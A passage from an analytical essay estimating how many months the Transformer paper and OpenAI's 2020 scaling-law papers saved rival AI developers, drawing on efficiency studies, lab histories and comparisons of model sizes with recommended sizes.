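A rival could also make up the difference with more compute. If its methods stay the same and its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months, the same gains are worth 17 and 11 months. The 8.4-month doubling time gives different answers because it applies to a rival whose compute is fixed but who keeps benefiting from other people's improvements.

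Most large developers had both growing compute and improving efficiency, with or without the paper. The product of the two then doubles every 3.5 months, so any given gain is worth fewer months than if only one were growing.

| Result | Gain | Other improvements only | More compute only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 24 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| Transformer at 2017 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | 53 months | 37 months | 22 months |
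| Transformer at 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | 71 months | 50 months | 29 months |
| Chinchilla's rule at 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 | 16 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Chinchilla's rule for a GPT-3 equivalent, Cottier | 3 | 13 months | 9 months | 5 months |

Uncertainty in the efficiency gains carries over to the estimates in months. With an 8.4-month doubling time, the confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' Transformer gain converts to 14 to 46 months, and their range of a two- to fourfold gain for Chinchilla's rule converts to 8 to 17 months.

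The column for other improvements is also partly circular, because the 8.4-month doubling time includes progress from the Transformer. If the Transformer accounts for 20% of the doublings, everything else doubled efficiency only every 10.5 months, and the 24 months become 30. The problem is much worse with Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, they found innovations that improved efficiency by only a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival would have needed almost 70 years to make up a factor of 352. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. If a few inventions produce most of the progress, a rival gains little by waiting for other improvements and has to find the invention, replace it with another one or get more compute.

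### How reliable the doubling time is

Some other evidence supports a doubling time of around eight months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it every nine months. But agreement between such figures can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an internet forum post, argues that three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months measure different things. Epoch AI found that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year.

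Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects more specifically to Ho and colleagues' assumption that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Some have better methods than others, and this probably influences how much text they train on. A statistical fit can then attribute improvements to the text when they came from the methods, or the reverse. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% if developers with better methods use more text, and as 93% if they use less.

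Whitfill also compares Ho and colleagues' fit with experiments that kept the method constant. The exponent β, which describes how quickly loss falls with more text, was about 0.37 in the experiments and 0.04 in the fit. Whitfill's first guess is that Ho and colleagues may overstate the rate of progress ninefold, though the exponents could differ for other reasons.

A ninefold error would turn the 16 months for Chinchilla's rule into about 12 years. It would change the Transformer's 24 months much less, because the gain of 7.2 comes from the same fit as the rate of other progress. If loss falls faster with more text than the fit implies, the Transformer's 4.6% advantage is worth less compute, but so is each year of other progress. The number of months is the ratio of the two, so most of the error cancels.

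Researchers also dispute what the progress consisted of. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests rather than by their losses, because losses on different collections aren't comparable. At the largest budget, the newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

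This result implies that efficiency doubles every 18 months instead of every 8.4, because text and recipes together improved it 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, Chinchilla's rule would be worth nearly three years to a rival with a fixed budget. The result doesn't contradict the estimates for the Transformer or Chinchilla's rule, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already uses a Transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best division between parameters and tokens in every case. Their factor of 3.7 for recipes is unrelated to Gundlach and colleagues' 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule.

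However, Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than Ho and colleagues'. Their models were too small for some improvements to show, and a different choice of recipes or text could have changed the result considerably. They also suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for large models, which can use almost any text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on text, so nobody has yet measured the contributions of text, recipes and scale together at the budgets of large developers.

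### When the months equal the speed-up

The table gives the value of each result in months. That value equals the rival's speed-up only if, without the result, the rival would have found no substitute and could not have bought more compute.

The speed-up from a paper is limited by the time a rival would have needed to find an equivalent design itself or the time other improvements would have taken to produce the same efficiency gain, whichever is shorter. Suppose other improvements would have taken 24 months to match the Transformer's gain of a factor of 7.2. If a rival would have had an equivalent design six months later, the speed-up is about six months. If it would have needed ten years, the speed-up for a given level of performance is still only about 24 months.

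More compute can shorten the delay further if the rival can pay for it. Cottier estimates that, with Chinchilla's rule, the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent costs about $0.96 million on machines rented at full price. Without the rule, the same performance costs about three times as much. At this scale, a company with good access to chips could therefore have made up for not having the rule by spending roughly $2 million more, and would have lost little time. But tripling the cost could prevent a university from doing the project, or prevent a company from training a model a hundred times as expensive.

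Extra compute was a poorer substitute for the Transformer, because recurrent networks make little use of additional processors. The compute-equivalent gain measures the number of operations, not how long they take. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may therefore be too low, since the Transformer also made it practical to use much more compute. A rival that could afford a very large training run but had only LSTMs might have fallen behind by more than the 10 to 24 months that a gain of 7.2 implies.

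## The Transformer paper, 2017

The Transformer let developers speed up training by adding processors, which recurrent networks had prevented. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year, and today's leading language models still use it or something close to it. How much time the paper saved OpenAI and other rivals depends on how soon someone else would have published an equivalent and how far rivals could have got with existing networks.

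### From recurrence to self-attention

A recurrent network summarizes the text it has read so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It updates this list one token at a time, so a 50-token sentence takes 50 steps. Developers could train on many sentences at once, but memory limited how many, especially when the sentences were long.

The running summary also makes distant connections hard to learn. If the last word of the sentence depends on the first, information about the first word has to be preserved through 49 updates, and training corrections have to pass back through all of them. The LSTM has extra components that preserve information for longer.

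In self-attention, the network updates every position directly from all the others. It first multiplies the list of numbers for each token by three tables of learned parameters, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what a position needs from the rest of the text, the key describes what it offers, and the value is the information it passes on. The network then compares each query with every key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The better the match, the more of that position's value goes into the result. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

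Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ contains the score of every query with every key. The softmax function turns the scores for one position into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a position's scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position's new representation is then 67% of the first token's value, 24% of the second's and 9% of the third's.

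Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. With the paper's 64 entries per key, random queries and keys typically give scores about 8 above or below zero before the division. Without it, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspect that training would then hardly change the parameters.

In self-attention, the calculation for one position doesn't depend on the result for any other, so a graphics processor can do them all as a few large matrix multiplications, the work it does fastest. Short texts also take less calculation. Apart from constant factors, a self-attention layer takes n²k operations and a recurrent layer nk², where n is the number of tokens and k is the number of values that represent each token. For 50 tokens and the paper's width of 512, that is 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13.1 million for recurrence.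 The two are equal at 512 tokens, and self-attention takes more for longer texts. The advantage in parallel processing applies only to training, because a finished model still generates its output one token at a time.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so the Transformer adds a pattern of numbers encoding position to each token. It also runs eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, since a single weighted average would blur different kinds of connection. Vaswani and colleagues took several other components from earlier work, including the shortcuts between layers and the method of keeping values in range. The main novelty was leaving out recurrence. According to NVIDIA, which hosted a panel with the paper's authors in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that it started getting better.

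The paper compares the Transformer with the best translation systems of the time. These included Facebook's ConvS2S and two Google systems. GNMT was a recurrent translator, and the mixture-of-experts system added specialised subnetworks to a recurrent design.

| System | German, BLEU | German, compute | French, BLEU | French, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
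| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller Transformer beat Facebook's single model by two points on German with a third of the compute. The French results are less clear. The smaller Transformer scored lowest in the table, though Facebook's single model took 45 times as much compute. The paper gives the larger Transformer's score as 41.8 in its abstract and 41.0 in its discussion of the results, and the lower figure would put it just behind Facebook's ensemble. A competitor reading the paper in 2017 saw a better translation system that needed much less compute. Apart from translation, the paper tested the design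 only on analysing English grammar, so its value for general language models was still a guess.

### Who used it, and when

Researchers could copy the design quickly. By May 2018, *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* had reported results from Transformers trained on a single GTX 1080, a graphics card sold mainly for computer games. The paper used an open-source toolkit called THUMT and Google's published settings, including the number of steps over which the learning rate rises. The model scored 26.37 on English-to-German translation, about one point below Google's smaller version.

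OpenAI released GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, in June 2018, so its uptake lag was 12 months. According to Steven Levy's *Wired* profile of the company, excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), OpenAI trained the model on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels, and then refined it on questions from Quora and passages from school exams. Google followed in October with BERT, a Transformer for analysing text, and made the smaller version about the same size as GPT-1 so it could compare the two. Google had therefore learned something from OpenAI in return within four months. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

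Recurrent networks remained in use after the Transformer paper. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of standard tasks for measuring how fast computers train neural networks, includes both the Transformer and GNMT, a recurrent network. GNMT was less accurate, but the benchmark's designers kept it because developers still used recurrent networks for many tasks.

Before the paper appeared, OpenAI was building language models from recurrent networks. Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, first trained one on two billion Reddit comments, and it failed. Because computing power was limited, he next used a smaller and more uniform collection, about 100 million Amazon product reviews, and trained a model to predict the next character. To his surprise, one part of the network came to track whether a review was favourable.

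Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company already suspected that a model good enough at predicting the next word would learn much else, but that its recurrent networks weren't capable enough. By his account, it was clear to him the day after the Transformer paper came out that the new design solved the networks' problem with connecting distant parts of a text. Radford told Levy that he made more progress with the Transformer in two weeks than he had in the previous two years.

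Both men were speaking after GPT had made OpenAI famous, and they had reason to favor a story of instant recognition. Radford's comparison also doesn't measure how much the paper sped OpenAI up. His two years included the failed Reddit experiment, and if Google had kept the Transformer secret, another laboratory might have published something similar while he was still working on recurrent networks. The accounts are more useful as evidence that OpenAI was not trying to replace recurrence itself. Nobody at the company has described such an attempt, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the strategy as pushing hard on a problem and trusting that OpenAI or somebody else in the field would find the missing ingredient. How soon OpenAI would have had an equivalent therefore probably depended on other laboratories.

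The paper also wasn't enough on its own. Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board, said that to benefit from the Transformer the company had to operate more like an engineering organisation, with fewer separate projects and more tedious work on one large model. Google had known about the design for longer than OpenAI but wasn't the first to work this way.

### How close other laboratories were

By the spring of 2017, researchers had published nearly all the parts of the Transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, introduced attention to machine translation in September 2014. Their recurrent network could draw on every word of the original sentence while producing each word of the translation. The next month, Facebook researchers published Memory Networks and DeepMind researchers published Neural Turing Machines, which also retrieve stored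 information by comparing it with a query. Three groups had developed related mechanisms within about two months, which suggests that someone would soon have discovered attention anyway.

Nearly three more years passed between the introduction of attention and a network without recurrence. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that one form of attention raised a recurrent translator's score by 2.8 points, and that a form restricted to part of the sentence added another 0.9. *Ilya's 30 Papers to Carmack*, a commentary on well-known papers in the field, says that countless researchers in this period attached attention to recurrent networks in every way they could think of. Most of the people working on attention took recurrence for granted.

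Some researchers had come closer to the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues list earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension, summarization, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and representing whole sentences. Most of these systems still contained a recurrent network. For example, the self-attentive sentence embedding that Zhouhan Lin and colleagues published in March 2017 applied attention to the output of an LSTM. The clearest exception was a small 2016 model by Ankur Parikh and colleagues, which compared pairs of sentences using attention and no recurrence. But that model is little evidence of how close rivals were, because it was also Google's work and one of its four authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, went on to start the Transformer project.

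Facebook was the developer best placed to invent the Transformer independently. Its ConvS2S model, published in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, had already dropped recurrence. It processed all positions at once during training, used attention between the original sentence and the translation, and encoded each token's position with learned numbers. But within a sentence it used convolution, which combines each word only with its neighbours, so connecting two distant words took many layers. The remaining step was to replace convolution with self-attention. Facebook had the staff and chips to try this, and its researchers had been working on attention since Memory Networks.

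The 2015 attention paper scored 23.0 on English to German translation by combining eight models, and Facebook's ensemble scored 26.36 in May 2017, a gain of 3.4 points in 21 months. At that rate, the best systems would have reached the larger Transformer's 28.4 about 13 months later, in June 2018. This rough extrapolation suggests that other laboratories would have matched the paper's translation quality in about a year even without its method. However, it is based on only two scores, and Google produced several of the systems in between. It also doesn't account for compute, of which Facebook's ensemble used more than three times as much as the larger Transformer.

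The project's history at Google suggests a longer delay. Uszkoreit began thinking about self-attention around 2014. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors preferred to apply what they had to Google's products, so he had to find new collaborators. His father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted that a network could do without recurrence, as did a colleague Jones told about the project. Uszkoreit has said that an early version did about as well as the best alternatives to LSTMs but no better than LSTMs. Then Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most experienced engineers, overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined it and rewrote the code. The results improved enough for the team to submit the paper in May 2017.

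A rival with the same idea could have built a mediocre version and given up. Small experiments would also have understated the Transformer's value, because its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold advantage over an LSTM at a low target loss, but only about 8-fold at a higher one. They warn that researchers may not recognise such an improvement until somebody pays for a large experiment. They also say some methods might do worse at small scale but better at large scale, and hardly anybody would pursue those.

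That argument fits the project's early months better than its final result. Once Google had a well-tuned Transformer, a twelve-hour training run was enough to show its advantage in translation. A rival needed persistence and careful engineering more than a large budget. In 2017, most people missed how much the design would matter outside translation. Niki Parmar, another of the paper's authors, said that of its three conference reviewers, one was extremely positive, one was positive and one thought it was OK.

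As Clancy concluded, rediscovery is more likely when a result's importance is easy to predict. That was true of better machine translation, since Google, Facebook and many universities were competing on the same test, but not yet of a general design for language models. If another group had rediscovered the Transformer, it would therefore most likely have been a translation team looking for a higher score, and OpenAI would then have learned of the design from that team's paper, as it did from Google's.

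### Whether another design would have served

Rivals needed good language models and might have built them without self-attention. NVIDIA reports that at the 2024 panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and Transformers to internal combustion. He said people could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam, "but it would just have been a pain".

Early results support him for small models. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, and a month later the Allen Institute for AI published ELMo. Both first trained an LSTM, instead of a Transformer, to predict words in a large body of text and then adapted the result to particular tasks, which is also the central idea of GPT-1. When OpenAI replaced the Transformer in GPT-1 with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points, and the LSTM did better on only one of the tasks. *GPT 2*, an encyclopedia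 article on GPT-1's successor, attributes the Transformer's advantage to a more structured memory than recurrence provides. The gap is considerable, but a company with only LSTMs would still have had a useful product.

Training larger models in a reasonable time takes thousands of processors working in parallel. State-space models, one recent design, can be trained in parallel even though they update a fixed-size summary as recurrent networks do, because their update rule is simple enough for a computer to work out many steps at once. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model, and reported that a 3-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice its size.

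In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, trained Mamba models and a Transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same text. The Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many tests but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the Transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Commercial developers have since adopted similar hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers.

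These models show that a mostly recurrent design can work at scale, but not that anybody would have built one in 2018. Their designers could compare them with Transformers and reuse training text, software and settings developed for Transformers. They also knew that large language models were worth the money. The weakness at learning from examples in the prompt is particularly important because that ability made GPT-3 famous. If OpenAI had trained an equally large recurrent model, it might have seen much less of that ability.

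Convolution was the most practical substitute for the Transformer in 2017, since Facebook already had a working convolutional system that used processors in parallel. That system scored about two BLEU points lower than the smaller Transformer on English-to-German translation and took three times the compute to train. A rival could have accepted these disadvantages and improved the design over time, and would have had good reason to try self-attention while doing so.

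### What Google and the authors have said about publishing

The authors expected the whole field to benefit. *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, a newspaper history of the project, quotes Shazeer as telling his colleagues that the work would make life much better "for all AI researchers". Google filed provisional patents for defensive purposes, not to stop others from using the design. The company reasoned at the time that it would gain from any advance in technology, whoever made it. By most accounts, its senior managers regarded the Transformer as one interesting project among many, so they probably never considered how publication might help competitors.

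Around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge Transformer instead. Even his co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous. Uszkoreit has said that Google could realistically have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. If so, Google was held back because it had not decided to spend the money, and keeping the paper secret would not have changed that.

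In 2023 Levy asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why Google hadn't been first with a product like ChatGPT. Pichai replied that it wasn't clear going first would have worked as well for Google, and that the company could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't think anyone at Google had realised what the paper meant.

Each of them has a reason to tell the story this way. Pichai has to explain to shareholders why a competitor made the first popular product from Google's invention, and calling it an advantage is easier than calling it a mistake. Altman's version credits OpenAI with seeing what the inventors missed, although Shazeer's proposal contradicts it. The authors, who have all left Google and mostly founded companies that use Transformers, benefit if people believe their paper changed everything. Shazeer's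 remark about the steam engine deserves some weight because it goes against that interest, making his own invention sound less necessary. Neither he nor the others have said how long rivals would have taken to find the design.

### How large the speed-up probably was

The efficiency studies by Gundlach and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues measured how much compute the Transformer saves. They did not estimate when somebody else would have invented it, so any figure for how much the paper sped up rival developers is a judgement.

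A reasonable central guess is that another group would have had an even chance of rediscovering the Transformer within 12 months. Facebook was one step away, several other groups were using self-attention, and everybody was competing on the same translation tests. This guess implies a 50% chance of rediscovery each year, about twenty times the rate for an ordinary scientific paper. An even chance within six months is hard to believe, given how long the last step took and how many people doubted it. An even chance within 24 months, or 29% a year, is plausible if one puts more weight on Google's difficulties.

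Without an equivalent design, a rival whose compute and other methods both kept improving would have needed about 10 months to make up the gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, and 22 months to make up the larger gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 2017 budgets. The speed-up is the shorter of this catch-up time and the time to rediscovery. Assuming the chance of rediscovery is the same each year, the average speed-ups in months are as follows.

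| Even chance of rediscovery within | Gap closes in 10 months | Gap closes in 22 months | Gap never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 months | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| 24 months | 9 | 16 | 35 |

The first two columns of results run from 6 to 16 months. The last column is too pessimistic for the models of 2018 and 2019, because LSTMs and convolution kept improving, but the second may be slightly optimistic, because recurrent networks use additional processors poorly. A fair range for OpenAI is 6 to 18 months, and the best single estimate is about a year. There is also a real chance of two years or more, because if rediscovery has a 50% chance each year, there is a 25% chance that nobody finds the design within two years.

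That range applies to a developer that was ready to use the design and had enough compute for it, as OpenAI did for GPT-1 and GPT-2. It is probably too low for anyone who wanted to train a model as large as GPT-3 by 2020, because the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows faster than the Transformer's own. It is too high for a company that started training large language models in 2021 or later. Somebody would probably have published an equivalent design by then, so the company would have lost little time if Google had not published the paper.

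## OpenAI's scaling-law papers, 2020

By 2019 any developer could build a Transformer, but it was harder to decide how large a model was worth paying for. NVIDIA had trained one with about 8 billion parameters by September 2019, five times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI's 2020 papers gave developers formulas for estimating how much better a larger model would perform. But researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had published similar results 25 months earlier, and nobody raced to build larger models, which suggests that such formulas may have little effect by themselves.

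### What OpenAI measured

In a power law, one quantity falls by the same percentage each time another doubles. Kaplan and colleagues fitted three such laws for a model's loss, each for the case where a single resource limits performance. For model size, they trained models of many sizes on all their text until the loss had almost stopped falling. For the amount of text, they trained models of one size on progressively smaller portions of it. For compute, they took the lowest loss any model size reached at each budget, then adjusted it for inefficient batch sizes.

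| What limits the model | Loss | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. N, the parameter count, excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The measurements spanned a factor of about a hundred million in compute and a million in parameters, but only a few hundred in text, so the evidence about text was the most limited.

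The returns to compute diminish steeply. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The curves still encouraged developers because they were smooth and showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs did as well as Transformers of the same size on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones. Most large developers had already chosen the Transformer, so this result mostly confirmed their choice.

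The advice on spending came from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

The left-hand term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever, and the right-hand term is the loss that further training would remove. A larger model lowers the left-hand term, but each step takes more compute, so the same amount of compute allows fewer steps. By this formula, the best compromise is to stop when the loss is about 10% above its final level. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers at the time typically stopped at 2%. Stopping at 10% instead, with 2.7 times as many parameters and about an eighth as many steps, reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. When compute grows tenfold, the model should grow about fivefold and the amount of text only twofold.

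A 65% saving in compute is a compute-equivalent gain of 2.9. That would put a rival about five months ahead if its compute and methods were both improving at the usual rates. This was the expected benefit of following the advice in January 2020, assuming that formulas fitted to small models would hold for large ones.

### A prediction for GPT-3

GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Putting this into the law for compute gives

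loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,650)^0.050 ≈ 84,900^0.050 ≈ 1.76.

At a loss of 1.76, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%. The study's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have taken about 14 petaflop/s-days to train on the standard schedule. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.33, or a probability of about 10%.

OpenAI later fitted a new curve to the GPT-3 family of models, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* lists its constants. At GPT-3's compute budget, the new curve gives a loss of 1.73, so the January formula was less than 2% off even when extrapolated more than 200-fold in compute. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the loss depends on the text and GPT-3's text was different.

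A rival with the January paper could have made the same calculation before spending millions of dollars, but would not have learned what a model with a loss of 1.76 could do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks, and that smooth curves can hide sudden changes in ability. The formula predicted how far the loss would fall, but not the commercial value of the improvement, which GPT-3 was the first model large enough to show.

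### Images, video and mathematics

The October 2020 paper extended the method to about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images with captions, and mathematical problems that a program had generated. OpenAI used nearly the same Transformer for all of them. The formula gained a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove:

loss = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α,

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute. Doubling the parameters cut the removable part by about 15% for video and 9% for images of 32 by 32 pixels. When OpenAI further trained its image models to recognise objects, the larger ones kept doing better even at sizes where their original loss had nearly stopped falling. Size helped less with mathematics. On problems harder than those in training, larger models did better only to the extent that they had also done better on the training problems.

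The paper gave rivals working on images or video a reason to expect that larger models would perform better there too. It came five months after GPT-3, so it can't have prompted any of the earliest attempts to match that model. It also repeated the January advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, with results from four more kinds of data that seemed to support it. The best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 in every medium, and the paper concludes that, even allowing for significant errors, data should grow more slowly than model size.

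### What Baidu and MIT had already published

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported power laws for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017). They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, then searched for the network that did best on each subset. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

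For models that predict words, the loss was proportional to the amount of training text raised to the power −0.066, so it fell 4.4% each time the text doubled. Two quite different recurrent designs gave nearly identical exponents. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so Hestness and colleagues suggested comparing designs in small experiments and scaling up the best one. They also suggested using the curves to plan purchases of data and computers. A planner at any large company could have read these findings as an argument for larger models.

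Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, went further in September 2019. The team, based mainly at MIT, combined data and model size in one formula:

error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c,

where n is the amount of data and m the number of parameters. DeepMind used a formula of the same form in the Chinchilla paper. To test it, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters on up to an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of the full-sized versions. On average the predictions were less than 5% off. But their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, about a thirty-seventh as many as OpenAI's largest.

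OpenAI and the MIT group apparently worked independently. Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that the MIT paper appeared after they had finished their own work. If so, OpenAI had its results by about September 2019 and waited four months to publish them. Two groups found a joint scaling law for data and model size at nearly the same time, which suggests that rivals would soon have had one even without OpenAI's paper.

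OpenAI added evidence from much larger Transformers, a scaling law for compute, and a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Baidu's results don't provide such a rule, because Hestness and colleagues asked which model size suits a given amount of text, regardless of compute. By their exponent of about 0.7, a model ten times as large goes with about 28 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues asked which combination of model size and text is best for a given amount of compute, and found that a model ten times as large goes with 2.3 times as much text. They pointed out that their result ran in the opposite direction to Baidu's. DeepMind's later rule, that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, lies between the two.

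### Why the earlier papers set off no race

By Baidu's exponent, halving the loss of a word model takes about 39,000 times as much text. OpenAI's figure, a million times as much compute, sounds at least as discouraging, so discouraging numbers can't be the reason.

The technology available in 2017 is a better explanation. Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, which gain little from extra processors, and the team ran out of computing capacity on its largest datasets. In the other three fields, more data also meant paying for more labelled images, transcribed speech or translated sentences. Ordinary text needs no labels, but in December 2017, six months before GPT-1, a better language model was mainly useful as a component of speech recognition and translation systems.

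These obstacles had mostly gone by September 2019, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper didn't set off a race either. Its models were tiny, and a university group couldn't afford to train a large one to prove the point. The response seems to have been academic. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which covers the same work, describes follow-up work by theorists trying to explain the power laws.

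OpenAI did act on the idea. Kaplan and colleagues list Baidu's paper among the work closest to their own, and Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote Baidu's paper, later co-wrote OpenAI's October 2020 paper. Baidu may therefore have sped up a rival by publishing, but because Jun moved to OpenAI, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from the paper and how much from people.

The two earlier papers suggest that a formula for returns to scale doesn't lead companies to spend money unless they also expect the result to be useful. The comparison is limited because neither paper gave a compute scaling law fitted to large Transformers, which is what a company planning an expensive training run needed most.

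### Whether rivals changed their plans

The January paper had only four months to influence rivals before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Any project that started later could have been a response to either paper, and citations can't show which, because a developer persuaded by GPT-3 would probably cite the January paper's formulas as well. Projects that began before May are therefore the most informative evidence of the January paper's own influence.

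Google published Meena, a conversational model, five days after Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in January 2020. Training Meena took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as GPT-3, so Google must have committed the compute before it could read OpenAI's formulas. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher at DeepMind, has said that colleagues there started enlarging language models before the paper came out, soon after he arrived in October 2019. He credits GPT-3 with giving the effort an organisational push.

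No rival published a model comparable to GPT-3 until the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in 2021, a year after GPT-3. Meta later planned and trained its copy of GPT-3 in only 78 days, using software and advice that didn't exist in early 2020. Even at half that speed, a company that started work in response to the January paper could have had a model by the autumn of 2020. But publication dates can be an unreliable guide, since DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and kept it secret for a year, and other companies may have had unpublished projects.

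This evidence suggests that the January paper started few large projects, or none. It could still have helped companies already committed to such projects, because a developer that can predict the result of a large run can notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a prediction. OpenAI fitted the October paper's type of formula to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main run began, it accurately predicted the final loss without using any partial results. A rival that copied the technique would be less likely to waste an expensive run, but it would gain time only if it would otherwise have had to repeat one.

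### Whether the advice misled rivals

If DeepMind's researchers are right that the 2020 advice helped lead rivals to train oversized models, those models should be close to the sizes the advice recommends. The table compares their actual sizes, in billions of parameters, with the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for the same compute.

| Model | Developer | Actual parameters | Actual tokens | Parameters by the formula | Tokens by the formula |
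|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 520 | 100 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 520 | 100 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 730 | 115 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | 270 | 1,080 | 130 |

Neither these developers nor OpenAI followed the formula. All four models are smaller than the recommended size and were trained on two to three times the recommended amount of text. The formula assumes small batches, which use compute efficiently but make training slow. With the larger batches that Kaplan and colleagues regard as a good compromise between speed and efficiency, it gives 310 to 650 billion parameters, still more than any of the four models has.

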